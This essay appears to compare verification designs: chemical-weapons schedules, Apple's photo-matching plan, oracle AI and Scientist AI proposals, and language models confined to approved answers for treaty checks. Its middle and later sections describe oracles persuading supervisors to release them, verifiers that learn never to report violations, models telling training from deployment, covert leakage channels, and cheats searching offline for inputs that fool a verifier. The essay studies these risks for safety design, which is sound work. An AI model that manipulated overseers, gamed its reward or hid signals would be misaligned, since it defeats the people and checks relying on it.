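Extending the database beyond the schedules has been harder to settle. At the OPCW's first review conference, in 2003, the organisation's scientific advisers proposed adding certain unscheduled chemicals. Some were impurities and breakdown products of scheduled agents, and others were potential weapons themselves. The advisers had good reason, because an unscheduled breakdown product may be the only trace of an agent left at a plant. But a factory could have a legitimate use for one of these chemicals, and showing the chemical's name on the inspectors' screen would reveal more about an honest company.

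The member states compromised by letting such data into the database but allowing its use during an inspection only if the inspected state agrees. This condition rests on decisions from 1997 and 2017. OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025) sets out the procedure for new entries. The Director-General must send the proposed list to all members at least 30 days before the Executive Council meets and justify including each chemical, for example because it is a breakdown product of mustard gas. Any state can ask for copies of the data and raise concerns. When the Council approved a batch in July 2025, which included tear gas, no state had done so.

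The procedure is open but slow. In 2025 the Validation Group was reviewing about 350 sets of data on unscheduled chemicals that it had evaluated earlier but that nobody had yet sent to the Council. The OPCW also wants to develop chemical forensics, which includes tracing a sample to its source. The group offered advice on this but recommended against expanding the database for now to hold forensic data.

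A different dispute arose when states tried to regulate a category instead of listing compounds. In December 2021 the members voted on a decision about law enforcement's use of sprayed chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision did not specify which chemicals it meant, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them used in farming and medicine. Russia had its own reasons to oppose the decision, but his complaint shows an advantage of a list. A company or an inspector can look up whether a compound is on it, while a category leaves room for argument about each case.

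None of this stopped the OPCW from gaining powers. In June 2018 a special conference set up an Investigation and Identification Team to establish who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. McLeish records that Russia called the decision illegitimate and far beyond the OPCW's mandate, and that Iran said it diverted the organisation from its technical nature. In November 2019, two days after the applause over the schedules, members voted 106 to 19 for a budget that included money for the team. The restrictions on the inspectors' instrument survived because the majority that wanted more from the OPCW could get it by creating a separate body.

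### Apple's plan to match photos

Apple's August 2021 plan covered photos that customers upload to iCloud, its online storage service. Matching would begin on the phone, before the upload. Apple would be the verifier and the phone's owner the prover, although the owner would have no part in negotiating the rule.

The phone would first calculate a hash of each photo. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a slightly altered copy would not match the original. Apple's version, NeuralHash, works from the visible features of the image, so a resized copy should get the same value as the original. But two unrelated pictures can occasionally share a value.

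The phone would then compare this value with a database of hashes of known abuse images from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Apple would encrypt the database so that the phone could use it but its owner could not read it. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* calls the comparison technique private set intersection, which finds the items two lists share without revealing the rest. The phone would not learn whether a photo matched, and Apple would learn nothing about the hashes of photos that did not. The phone would put the hidden result and an encrypted, reduced copy of the photo into a "safety voucher", and upload the voucher with the photo.

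Apple could not open the vouchers until an account passed a threshold number of matches. TidBITS's *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children* gives the figure as 30, from Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi. The lock is a method called threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them rebuilds it and any smaller number reveals nothing. With a threshold of two, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each piece is one point on the line. A single point fits lines of every slope, so the key could be anything, while two points fix the line. For a threshold of 30 the line becomes a curve,

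y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₉x²⁹

which 30 points determine and 29 do not. Each matching photo gives Apple one more point.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple would compare the reduced copies with the database again, using a second, independent hash. According to Apple, as quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, this would catch innocent images that someone had altered to trick NeuralHash. Apple employees would then look at the copies and report confirmed abuse. The system would therefore release nothing usable about an account with a few matches, but it would release pictures from an account with more than 30. Apple needed evidence before it accused anyone, so a one-bit verdict would not have been enough.

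*Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) reports Apple's claim that the chance of a false positive was one in a trillion. The threshold of 30 matches makes this figure plausible. If one innocent photo in 10,000 matched by mistake, a library of 50,000 photos would produce five false matches on average. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about one in 35 trillion. In practice they might not be independent, since people take many nearly identical pictures of the same scene. The claim also covers only mistakes in matching. If somebody put a picture of a protest banner on the list, every copy of it would match correctly, and the error rate would not change.

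### The objection to a list that can hold anything

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that client-side scanning, which searches data on a person's own device, can fail, be evaded by criminals and be abused by the powerful. Its central objection is that such scanning could expand to other content. The phone compares fingerprints without any information about what they depict, so the mechanism isn't limited to one kind of content. A system that began with child abuse images would therefore face enormous pressure to look for other things, and there would be little to stop it once it was on every phone.

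Apple commissioned assessments of the cryptography, and critics mostly did not dispute it. Pinkas wrote in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, that the system could reveal no information about anything other than child abuse material. The cryptography guarantees only that nothing leaks about photos that do not match the list. The two claims are equivalent only as long as the list contains nothing but abuse images, which mathematics cannot ensure.

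By the time *Bugs in our Pockets* appeared in October, Apple had answered earlier versions of the objection. It said in August that it would refuse any government's demand to add other images. It also described safeguards that did not depend only on its word. The list would include only hashes submitted by at least two child protection organisations under different governments. Every phone would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a hash of it so that people could check their copy. Apple's reviewers would also see the pictures, and would not report one that showed, for example, a protest banner.

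These safeguards would have made secret misuse harder. The two-jurisdiction rule resembles the requirement that both superpowers agree before a treaty verifier gets a new question, and it would stop a single government from adding an image through its own child protection agency. But Apple wrote the rule and could change it, and a government with power over Apple's sales could try to force a change by law. The published hash would show that the list had changed but not what was new, and since honest updates also change the hash, a change would not raise suspicion. Human review would protect users only as long as the reviewers were free to ignore a match.

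Nobody ever tested Apple's promise, because the system did not launch. Notes added to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* record that Apple had postponed the system by 4 September 2021 and scrapped it by September 2023. When Apple explained the decision in August 2023, it gave much the same reason as its critics. It said that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance and could create a desire to search other services for other types. Apple also had commercial reasons to abandon an unpopular plan, but its explanation is still significant because the company had designed the safeguards and no longer argued that they were enough.

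### Open lists and hidden lists

The OPCW inspects factories in the same states that amend the chemical schedules. These states see each proposal in advance, any one of them can force a debate, and each can refuse the use of unscheduled data on its own territory. A company is in a weaker position because it depends on its government to object for it. Apple's customers' only option would have been to stop storing their photos in iCloud.

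Openness made the chemical list slow to change, because objections, talks and reference data all add delay. During that delay, a blinded instrument can miss a known weapon. Apple could have updated its list along with the phone's software. Fast updates help when abusers keep producing new images, but they also mean that an improper entry could reach millions of phones before anyone outside Apple had a reason to ask about it.

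A public list also lets weapons makers see what inspectors are looking for. Member states of the chemical weapons treaty accept this partly because the treaty bans unlisted agents too, and investigators of an alleged attack can search for anything. Apple could not make its list public, because nobody can publish child abuse images for people to check, and offenders could test their collections against a readable list of the images' hashes.

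AI verifiers would face both situations. A treaty can publish a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and it can publish a list of hashes of approved programs if each party has already examined the programs. Secret questions that test a model for knowledge of biological weapons are closer to Apple's database, since the prover cannot read them. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule could be adapted by requiring experts from both sides to approve every question. A company whose model was being tested would still have to trust those experts about what was on the list.

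## AI that answers questions but does not act: oracle designs and Scientist AI

A highly capable AI verifier might distort its results to bring about some outcome. This concern did not arise with the OPCW's instrument or Apple's matching software, which only compare one item with another. Researchers first studied it using a hypothetical system called an oracle AI, which affects the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle AI and found considerable difficulties even with so restricted a system.

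The original idea was an oracle that could answer any question. A narrow verifier is closer to what *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) calls a domain-specific oracle, which handles only one kind of question, such as mathematical calculations.

### How an answer can change the world

An oracle has influence because people act on what it tells them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes dangers such as an oracle that feigns goodwill, offers bribes or gives advice whose side effects lead to its release. It also mentions informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the "oracle" often persuaded the supervisor to release it.

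An oracle could also mislead people without trying to escape. If its training rewards accurate predictions, it can raise its score by steering users towards easy questions, or by making the world simpler and so easier to predict. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects these worries from Bostrom's work, along with his concern that even an oracle that works perfectly gives great power to whoever controls it.

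A treaty verifier could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its training penalises it whenever a later investigation contradicts its verdict, and governments investigate only when it reports a violation. It would then score best by never reporting a violation. A badly chosen reward, the score that training teaches a system to maximise, could cause this even if the verifier had no ambitions.

### Choosing from a short list

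Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would earn the highest possible reward by escaping, and could give at least one answer that would lead to its release. One of their designs prevents the oracle from giving such an answer, and the other ensures that it gains nothing by doing so.

The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers, L, that its designers have judged safe, much as some working language models can give only approved replies. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the list names companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. After the week ends, the oracle's reward for naming company o is

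R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the company's final rank. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

For a compliance check, the question could be whether any training run at a data centre passed 10²⁴ FLOP last quarter, and the list would contain only "yes" and "no". After a joint team has gone through the full records, the formula for two answers gives 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one.

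This design is safe only if each answer on the list is harmless, and that depends on what people have connected to the answer. A verifier cannot talk anyone into anything by answering "yes", but if that answer automatically shut down the data centre, the verifier would have the power to act, even though its output was still one bit.

Each reward must also cover only one answer. A system that gains from events many questions later might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Deleting the data after each check does not prevent this, because training can instil a habit that needs no memory. Splitting a question between two oracles creates the same risk. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to five bits but need ten bits to choose among 1,024 possibilities. If two oracles supply five bits each, and nobody can check the first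 half before the second arrives, together they can deliver a dangerous message. For a treaty, this is a reason to settle each verdict before asking the next question, and to be wary of adding questions that look harmless separately.

The last requirement is that announcing an answer should not change which answer is best. A forecast that a share will rise can make it rise. Whether a past training run complied with the rules is a good question for this kind of oracle because the run can no longer change. However, an operator that broke the rules may destroy the evidence if it hears the verdict before the auditors arrive, and the wrong answer would then earn the reward. The parties could avoid this by auditing randomly chosen sites, whatever the verdict, before announcing it.

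### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle takes that remedy further. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually its operators switch it off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. Occasionally the draw triggers an "erasure": nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the truth to emerge and scores the oracle against it. The reward is

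R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Manipulating a reader earns nothing, because the oracle can be rewarded only when it has no reader.

In the compliance example, F is 1 if a run passed the limit and 0 if none did, and the oracle answers with the probability that F is 1. Suppose the draw hides 5 per cent of answers and the parties fully audit those sites. If the records support a 20 per cent chance of a violation, answering 0.2 gives an expected score of −0.16 in an erasure, compared with −0.20 for answering 0 and −0.25 for answering 0.5, so the honest probability scores best. Because erasures happen only 5 per cent of the time, all three scores are multiplied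 by 0.05, which leaves their order unchanged.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because a company made 70 per cent of the profit it would have made without a prediction, plus 60 per cent of the profit the network predicted. If both figures were 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden but not when the public saw them, because it had learned to predict what happens when nobody reads its predictions. Publishing an answer about a finished training run cannot change what happened in that run, so a compliance verifier judging finished runs would avoid this error.

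At 1,000 checks a year, a verifier with a 5 per cent erasure rate would still give no verdict on 50 of them, and each of those would need a full audit of the kind the verifier was supposed to replace. The parties could not fill the gap by asking another copy the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate that people would read the second one's answer, which would undo the design. The automated scorer also has to resist manipulation.

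*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so real answers can be kept. That would make the audits unnecessary, but both parties would have to confirm that the system plans this way, and nobody can yet determine this from a neural network's weights.

### A predictor without goals

Both oracle designs assume a system that pursues reward, and arrange the reward so that pursuing it does no harm. Scientist AI is a proposal to train a system that pursues no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, set it out with Cohen and others in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares the intended system to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict that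 an apple will fall but contain no preference about whether it hits someone.

Limiting a model to answering questions does not by itself keep it from behaving like an agent. Gwern thought the possibility that a pure predictor might do so was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. People with aims wrote that text, and a model that learns to continue it can learn to imitate their aims too.

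*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training data pipeline that would record measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs as facts, and nearly everything else as claims with a source and date. The model would then learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true given all this evidence, instead of predicting which words come next.

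The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no score may depend on what happens after the model gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer asked to predict a World Cup match in which he plays. He can make sure he is right by predicting that his team will lose and then playing badly. A model that learns only from a fixed body of past evidence would gain nothing by influencing events to match its predictions.

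The predictor can answer directly, or it can use a component called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, for the predictor to evaluate. Ordinary code around the predictor, known as the "scaffold", calls it and controls what is released.

If asked whether a run at some site passed 10²⁴ FLOP, such a system might return a probability of 0.2. It would treat the site's own log as a claim by the operator and consider both honest record-keeping and falsification as explanations, as a verifier should. A probability given to two decimal places can take 101 values, so it can release nearly seven bits, and an explanation would release far more. To stay within a one-bit budget, the scaffold would have to convert the probability into a yes or no, using a cut-off the parties had agreed on.

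### Using the predictor to check other systems

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of harm with and without its release. In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the statement is true and a 30 per cent chance that releasing that figure would cause harm. The system therefore returns only "noprediction".

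The formal test compares the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), with and without the answer. If the risk of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, releasing it would raise the log-odds from about −4.6 to −0.8. The scaffold would withhold the answer if that rise of 3.7 exceeded a preset limit. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that a system of this kind may withhold what it knows but will not lie.

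Scientist AI could use the same calculation to estimate the harm that another AI agent's next action might cause, and block the action if the risk were too high. Bengio thinks such a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A verifier that adds up the computation recorded in a log has an easier job, and could be much less capable than the models it helps to regulate.

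Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, and they prove a bound on the probability under stated assumptions. They reason that a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm. Few of the predictors that training could produce would do that, they argue, and nothing in the training would push towards those few.

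The bound does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which are the most likely failure for a treaty verifier, and a single mistaken "no" could hide a forbidden model. The argument also requires that nobody has curated the training data to mislead, but a state under inspection has a strong incentive to do so. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but they do not give a finished method for doing it.

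### What LawZero has built

The 2026 paper is theoretical. LawZero's announcement of it, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no results from a Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero plans to start with a guardrail that fits onto existing commercial models.

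LawZero researchers disturbed the internal signals of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a particular sentence, either by blanking some signals or by adding random noise. They asked each model which sentence they had disturbed, and report that all the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often without error. Developers blank signals in this way during some kinds of training, so a model might be able to tell training from real use. Any design that relies on good behaviour in training carrying over to real checks would then be less secure.

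Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says critics worry that the approach may be less sound in practice than on paper. They also worry that it may arrive too late, because frontier models are advancing so fast and are so expensive to match. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. That would reduce the cost of adopting it, but nobody has yet demonstrated it at the scale of the largest models.

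### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's essay makes two arguments against relying on AI that only answers. The economic argument is that humans slow things down. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, a faster machine can at most double the speed, so competitors gain by removing the person. Users also want results more than advice. Gwern therefore expected people to choose agents unless agents were considerably worse. The market has largely gone that way. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says developers are building agents because their users want them.

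This pressure is weaker on a verifier that checks past records. Two governments that fear each other's influence over it do not compete to make it act faster, and people have time to discuss the result of a quarterly check. The pressure grows if the parties want to stop a violation in progress. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Governments that took days to respond could punish such a run but not prevent it, so somebody would propose letting the verifier cut the power.

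Armstrong describes a related route from tool to agent in *Tools want to become agents*. If people ask a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool act, because it may be the most capable resource they have. A verifier asked whether a run passed a limit never has to produce a plan, but one asked how best to catch cheats might well recommend a larger role for itself.

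Gwern also argues that agents give better answers because they can choose what to look at. On a simple learning problem, choosing examples that halve the remaining possibilities cuts the number needed for an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). An error rate of one in 1,000 might then take about ten well-chosen examples instead of 1,000 random ones. The same halving exposes a secret threshold in a few questions. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, the Go program, which reached professional level by learning from human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

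When a verifier answers one fixed question, how much it gains from choosing where to look depends on the evidence. If the log is complete and accurate, a program can read every line and add up the FLOP, so this choice would only save time. Gwern also counts a network's decision to spend more computation on a difficult passage as a kind of agency, but a verifier could make that decision without acting on anything outside itself.

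Investigation helps far more against a prover who cheats. Suppose a prover splits a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP into six equal jobs and scatters them among 10,000 others. A verifier that reads 200 jobs at random has about an 11 per cent chance of seeing any of the six, and each job on its own would be under the limit. An investigator that read one of them could notice that it began from a partly trained model, find the job that produced that model, and work back through the rest. The drawback is that neither side would know beforehand which records the investigator would open. Auditors that follow a jointly signed plan inside a sealed computer are meant to keep some of the benefit while reducing that uncertainty.

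Gwern argues that agents can never be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer. This argument is about ability, but the parties to a treaty also need to know that the verifier will only answer questions, which is much harder to check in an agent than in a system that can do nothing else. They may reasonably prefer a weaker verifier that both sides can inspect. Eric Drexler, who wrote the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, replies on economic grounds that narrow tools will win in the market despite the benefits of agency.

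Bengio responds by separating the two functions. The Explainer searches for hypotheses without acting on the world, and any action happens in the scaffold, where people can read the code. Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, which would answer the objection that people want agents. LawZero says that it is currently researching agentic extensions, and that the safety case does not by itself cover larger agents built on the predictor. A verifier of this design could therefore gain the power to act through a change to its scaffold, with the predictor's weights unchanged, and a treaty that fixed only the weights would not cover that change.

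## A language model limited to a short list of approved answers

LawZero hopes to make a model safe by training it differently. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google proposed using an ordinary language model and building the limits into the system around it. Their 2025 paper, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, calls this a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME). The model acts as a trusted third party that receives both sides' secrets and releases only the result.

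Their opening example is an old puzzle in cryptography, in which two rich people want to know which of them has more money without disclosing how much they have. They agree on a model, such as Google's Gemma, and on a prompt that tells it to answer "first" if the first person's number is bigger and "second" otherwise. They also agree that each input must be a 32-bit whole number and that the system will release only one of those two words. The system therefore takes in 64 bits of secrets and releases one bit. The short list resembles that of a low-bandwidth oracle, but its purpose here is to protect the users' secrets rather than to stop a scheming AI from persuading people to let it out.

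Limiting the input matters as much as limiting the output. If a field accepts only a number, one person can't use it to tell the model to ignore the other person's number and answer "first". A verifier that reads code or documents loses most of that protection.

### Three properties and an imaginary machine

Shumailov and colleagues require the model to be stateless, which also keeps it from treating people differently because of an earlier visit. They also require explicit information flow, meaning that the parties agree in advance on what may go in and out, and can check that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be trustworthy and capable enough to do the task as the parties expect. In early 2025, the researchers considered these requirements only partly achievable.

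They illustrate full success by imagining a chip with an open model built into the hardware. The parties X-ray the chip and compare the image with the blueprints. A hardware procedure erases its memory, a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) surrounds it, and the users can cut the power at any time. The chip can display only a number from 1 to 10.

The builders of warhead detectors have tried most of these measures on much simpler machines. The X-ray check is the hardest to apply to AI verifiers, because inspectors cannot yet rule out hidden circuits in a modern chip. For now, Shumailov and colleagues would use TEEs, but they found that the sealed mode of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors had no mechanism to guarantee statelessness, so operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between uses.

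### What cryptography can prove

The two rich people don't need a language model, since cryptographers solved their problem in the 1980s with secure multi-party computation. Shumailov and colleagues explain the usual technique with two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they have in common. Each company writes a row of digits, with a 1 for each age group it has and a 0 for each it doesn't. The rows 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 have one group in common. A small circuit can count the positions where both rows have a 1. One company encrypts the circuit and its own row. The other obtains the keys that correspond to its row, without revealing which keys it took, and runs the circuit without being able to read it. The first company then supplies the key that decrypts the result.

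Zero-knowledge proofs suit a party that already has an answer and wants to convince someone else of it. In the standard example, lines join some of the points in a set, and the prover claims to have given each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover shuffles the colours and seals each point's colour in a digital envelope. The verifier picks one line and opens the envelopes at its two ends. Because of the shuffle, seeing two different colours reveals nothing useful. The prover then reshuffles the colours, and they repeat the test. With 30 lines, each round has at least a 1 in 30 chance of exposing a false colouring, so the chance that it survives 300 rounds is at most about 1 in 26,000.

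Both methods need a precisely stated question. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025), gives examples they can't answer, such as which of two business plans is the riskier investment. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that research groups could use a TCME to learn whether they are working on the same problem without showing each other their plans. No one knows how to design a circuit that decides whether two problems are the same, but a language model can attempt an answer.

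A TCME gives a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic proof. Cryptographic proofs rest on mathematical problems that experts believe to be hard, while confidence in a TCME rests on tests of the model and trust in the environment it runs in. Shumailov and colleagues expect part of this gap to be permanent, because a question in everyday language may not correspond to any exact function that one could prove something about.

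The language model itself can be run under cryptographic protection, but this is slow. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a system that needs about five minutes for each token (a word or piece of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas a trusted execution environment (TEE) adds less than 7 per cent to the running time. Even if the cryptographic method were faster, it would prove only that the agreed model had produced the answer, not that the answer was correct.

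### The colouring experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested whether a model could replace the colouring proof. They generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 points, with a one in ten chance of a line between any two points. They gave each graph and a colouring to Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models at the time, and told it to answer YES if the colouring was correct and NO otherwise.

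The model was right 35 per cent of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83 per cent were correct, but it approved only 14 per cent of the correct ones, so an honest prover would have failed the check six times out of seven.

Gemini's YES was weak evidence that a colouring was correct, because the model approved about 14 per cent of the correct colourings and 8 per cent of the wrong ones. Shumailov and colleagues are therefore generous in concluding that it was at least relatively precise when it answered YES. Taken together, the three figures imply that about 73 per cent of the colourings in the test were correct. A machine that always answered YES would have had 73 per cent precision and been right twice as often as Gemini.

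The prompt also numbered the colours inconsistently, telling the model that they ran from 1 to 3 and then giving an example numbered 0 to 2. A strict reader could reject any colouring that used a 0. The model may have given fewer correct answers as a result, and two delegations could easily approve a similar mistake in a treaty.

The abstract claims that a TCME can already solve some simple classic cryptographic problems, but the colouring test is the only measured experiment in the paper, which gives no success rates for the millionaires or the age groups. The result is also weak evidence about models in late 2026, which are far more capable. The models wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than they checked one correctly themselves, which is a more durable finding. A verifier could therefore have the model write a program, which both sides read before an ordinary computer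 runs it on the secret data.

### Working versions in 2026

Schneier called the idea "still mostly science fiction" in March 2025. By September 2026, Duddu and He had built what they describe as the first implementation, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). In one of their tasks, others ask questions about a document a party has submitted, and the answers must not reveal names, places and dates that the owner considers sensitive.

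Without protection, two of the models disclosed sensitive details in every answer to a hostile prompt, and the third did so in more than half. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such prompts and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites suspicious ones. Leaks fell to 3 per cent or less. This measured rate does not prove a limit on leaks, and it excludes any secret that their software failed to label as sensitive beforehand.

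The models need all these protections because they answer in free text. A model limited to two permitted answers cannot be tricked into writing out a name. But neither approach improves the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference answers, the unprotected models scored between 0.64 and 0.81, and the protected ones between 0.62 and 0.80.

In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model in a TEE reads someone's private records and issues a certificate, for example that the person's purchases show real expertise in making espresso. The system guarantees that the agreed model ran faithfully on data from approved sources. They point out that the claim can still be false, because a person can buy coffee equipment to look like an expert. When they simulated this on real Amazon purchase histories, a modest budget noticeably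 shifted the score.

They also found that secrets could leak through answers that look correct to the certificate's recipient. Whoever fine-tunes the model could train it to give men even scores and women odd ones, while keeping every score within a point of an honest one. Restricting the valid outputs substantially limited this attack in their tests, though they expect more expressive certificates to be more vulnerable.

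### "Was this code used to train above the limit?"

Suppose two governments adopt the design to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. They agree on an open model and the question it will answer. The laboratory under inspection feeds in its code and logs, which must match hashes the laboratory handed over earlier, and the system can answer only YES or NO.

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the verifier relies on the box to "accurately generate a disclosure in a pre-agreed format", and the prover relies on it to reveal nothing else. The two-word list largely meets the prover's need, but it does nothing to make the answers accurate, since a model that answered at random would also stay within the one-bit limit.

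Even a fairly good model could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of honest laboratories, and that one check in 1,000 involves a real violation. A thousand checks would then produce about ten false alarms for every true one. The governments could not tell which were false, because the model gives its verdict without reasons. Asking again would help little because the model would probably repeat its mistake on the same evidence, and each reworded question would release another bit of information.

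The wording causes a different kind of error. A common estimate of the computation in a training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the limit of 10²⁴. If a hardware fault spoils part of the run and the laboratory repeats a fifth of it, the total rises to just over the limit. Whether the laboratory broke the rule then depends on whether the spoiled work counts. The question put to the verifier doesn't specify this, so the answer depends on the verifier's interpretation, which may be based on how engineers in its training data used the word "train". The two governments may have made different assumptions about spoiled work, and the one-word answer will not show which interpretation the verifier used.

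The same thing happens in a regulatory audit that Shumailov and colleagues sketch. The regulator wants to know whether a business keeps its promises, such as never storing passwords unencrypted, which is a fairly exact rule. But their sample prompt tells the model to output YES only if the business stores private data in a way that would "endanger the customer in case of compromise", and a list of home addresses might or might not qualify. Taken literally, "only if" also permits a model that never outputs YES. Vague rules make the covert channel in πCreds easier to hide, too. The prover will notice a plainly wrong verdict, but if either answer is defensible, a doctored model can choose between them based on a secret.

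The governments could specify in the agreement whether spoiled work counts, and an ordinary program, rather than a language model, could then add up the log. A reader made a similar objection under Schneier's post, saying that the two people comparing incomes could agree on a trivial program that takes both figures and announces the result. Treaties should use such programs wherever possible, because both sides can read a short program and predict what it will do.

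That leaves the language model with questions that are hard to word exactly, such as whether code labelled as a weather simulation actually trains a neural network. The laboratory has a motive to fool the model on these questions. Schneier thinks it is reasonable to trust an agreed model because each side can test it "a gazillion times" in its own lab. A cheat can use the same access to look for failures, and Shumailov and colleagues concede that open models let attackers prepare deceptive inputs offline. If one disguise in 10,000 fools the model, a laboratory that tries 50,000 on its own copy has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding one that works. The output budget doesn't prevent this, because none of these trials goes through the real verifier. The parties could reduce the danger by collecting hashes of the code when it runs and only later choosing the model at random from several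 candidates, so that the cheat would need a disguise that works on all of them.

### A footnote about who picks the questions

Shumailov and colleagues say the parties should ideally agree on the model, the prompt and the limits. In a footnote, they allow exceptions in which the trusted party could have "limited authority to decide what queries to run or not run". They add that this flexibility needs to be carefully balanced against transparency and control.

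Some of this authority could protect the prover, since a neutral host might refuse a question that looked like an attempt to extract a secret. But a refusal that depends on the data also reveals information, so a system that can return YES, NO or a refusal can release up to 1.6 bits instead of one. If the host or the model can choose among 16 approved questions after seeing the data, and the other side learns which one it chose, the choice and a YES or NO answer can together release up to five bits. Choosing the question at random before any data arrives would remove the extra four bits.

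The footnote matters more for its effect on the fixed question. A verifier that picks its own queries from a list is still some way from an inspector agent, but someone will have to decide how long the list is. Adding a query takes only a sentence, whereas changing what Kowitt and colleagues' warhead detector measures means physically adjusting a circuit. Duddu and He present the ease of rewriting a prompt as an advantage, and suggest further uses such as interpreting misspelled ballots and judging bids in private auctions.

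Google already runs a related system whose question its developers can change at will. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a small Gemma model in a TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. The transcripts come from users who have opted in to help improve the app. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software resets the model completely after each upload. Google sees only totals, and the system adds random noise to them under a standard called differential privacy. At the setting Lagzdin and Ramage give, one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance for failure.

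Each phone attaches a policy to its upload that fixes the noise settings and how often the upload may contribute to a result, but not the model's prompt. Lagzdin and Ramage explain that developers can change the prompt frequently because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the prompt is. Transcripts used to find out whether people record business meetings could also be used to find out whether they sound frustrated, which is one of Lagzdin and Ramage's sample questions. Google was still presenting the system in June 2026, in the conference talk *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026). This arrangement is sensible for statistics about a crowd, but a treaty verifier cannot copy the noise because it has to reveal what one particular party did. The system does show that a strict limit on leakage can coexist with an unlimited choice of questions.

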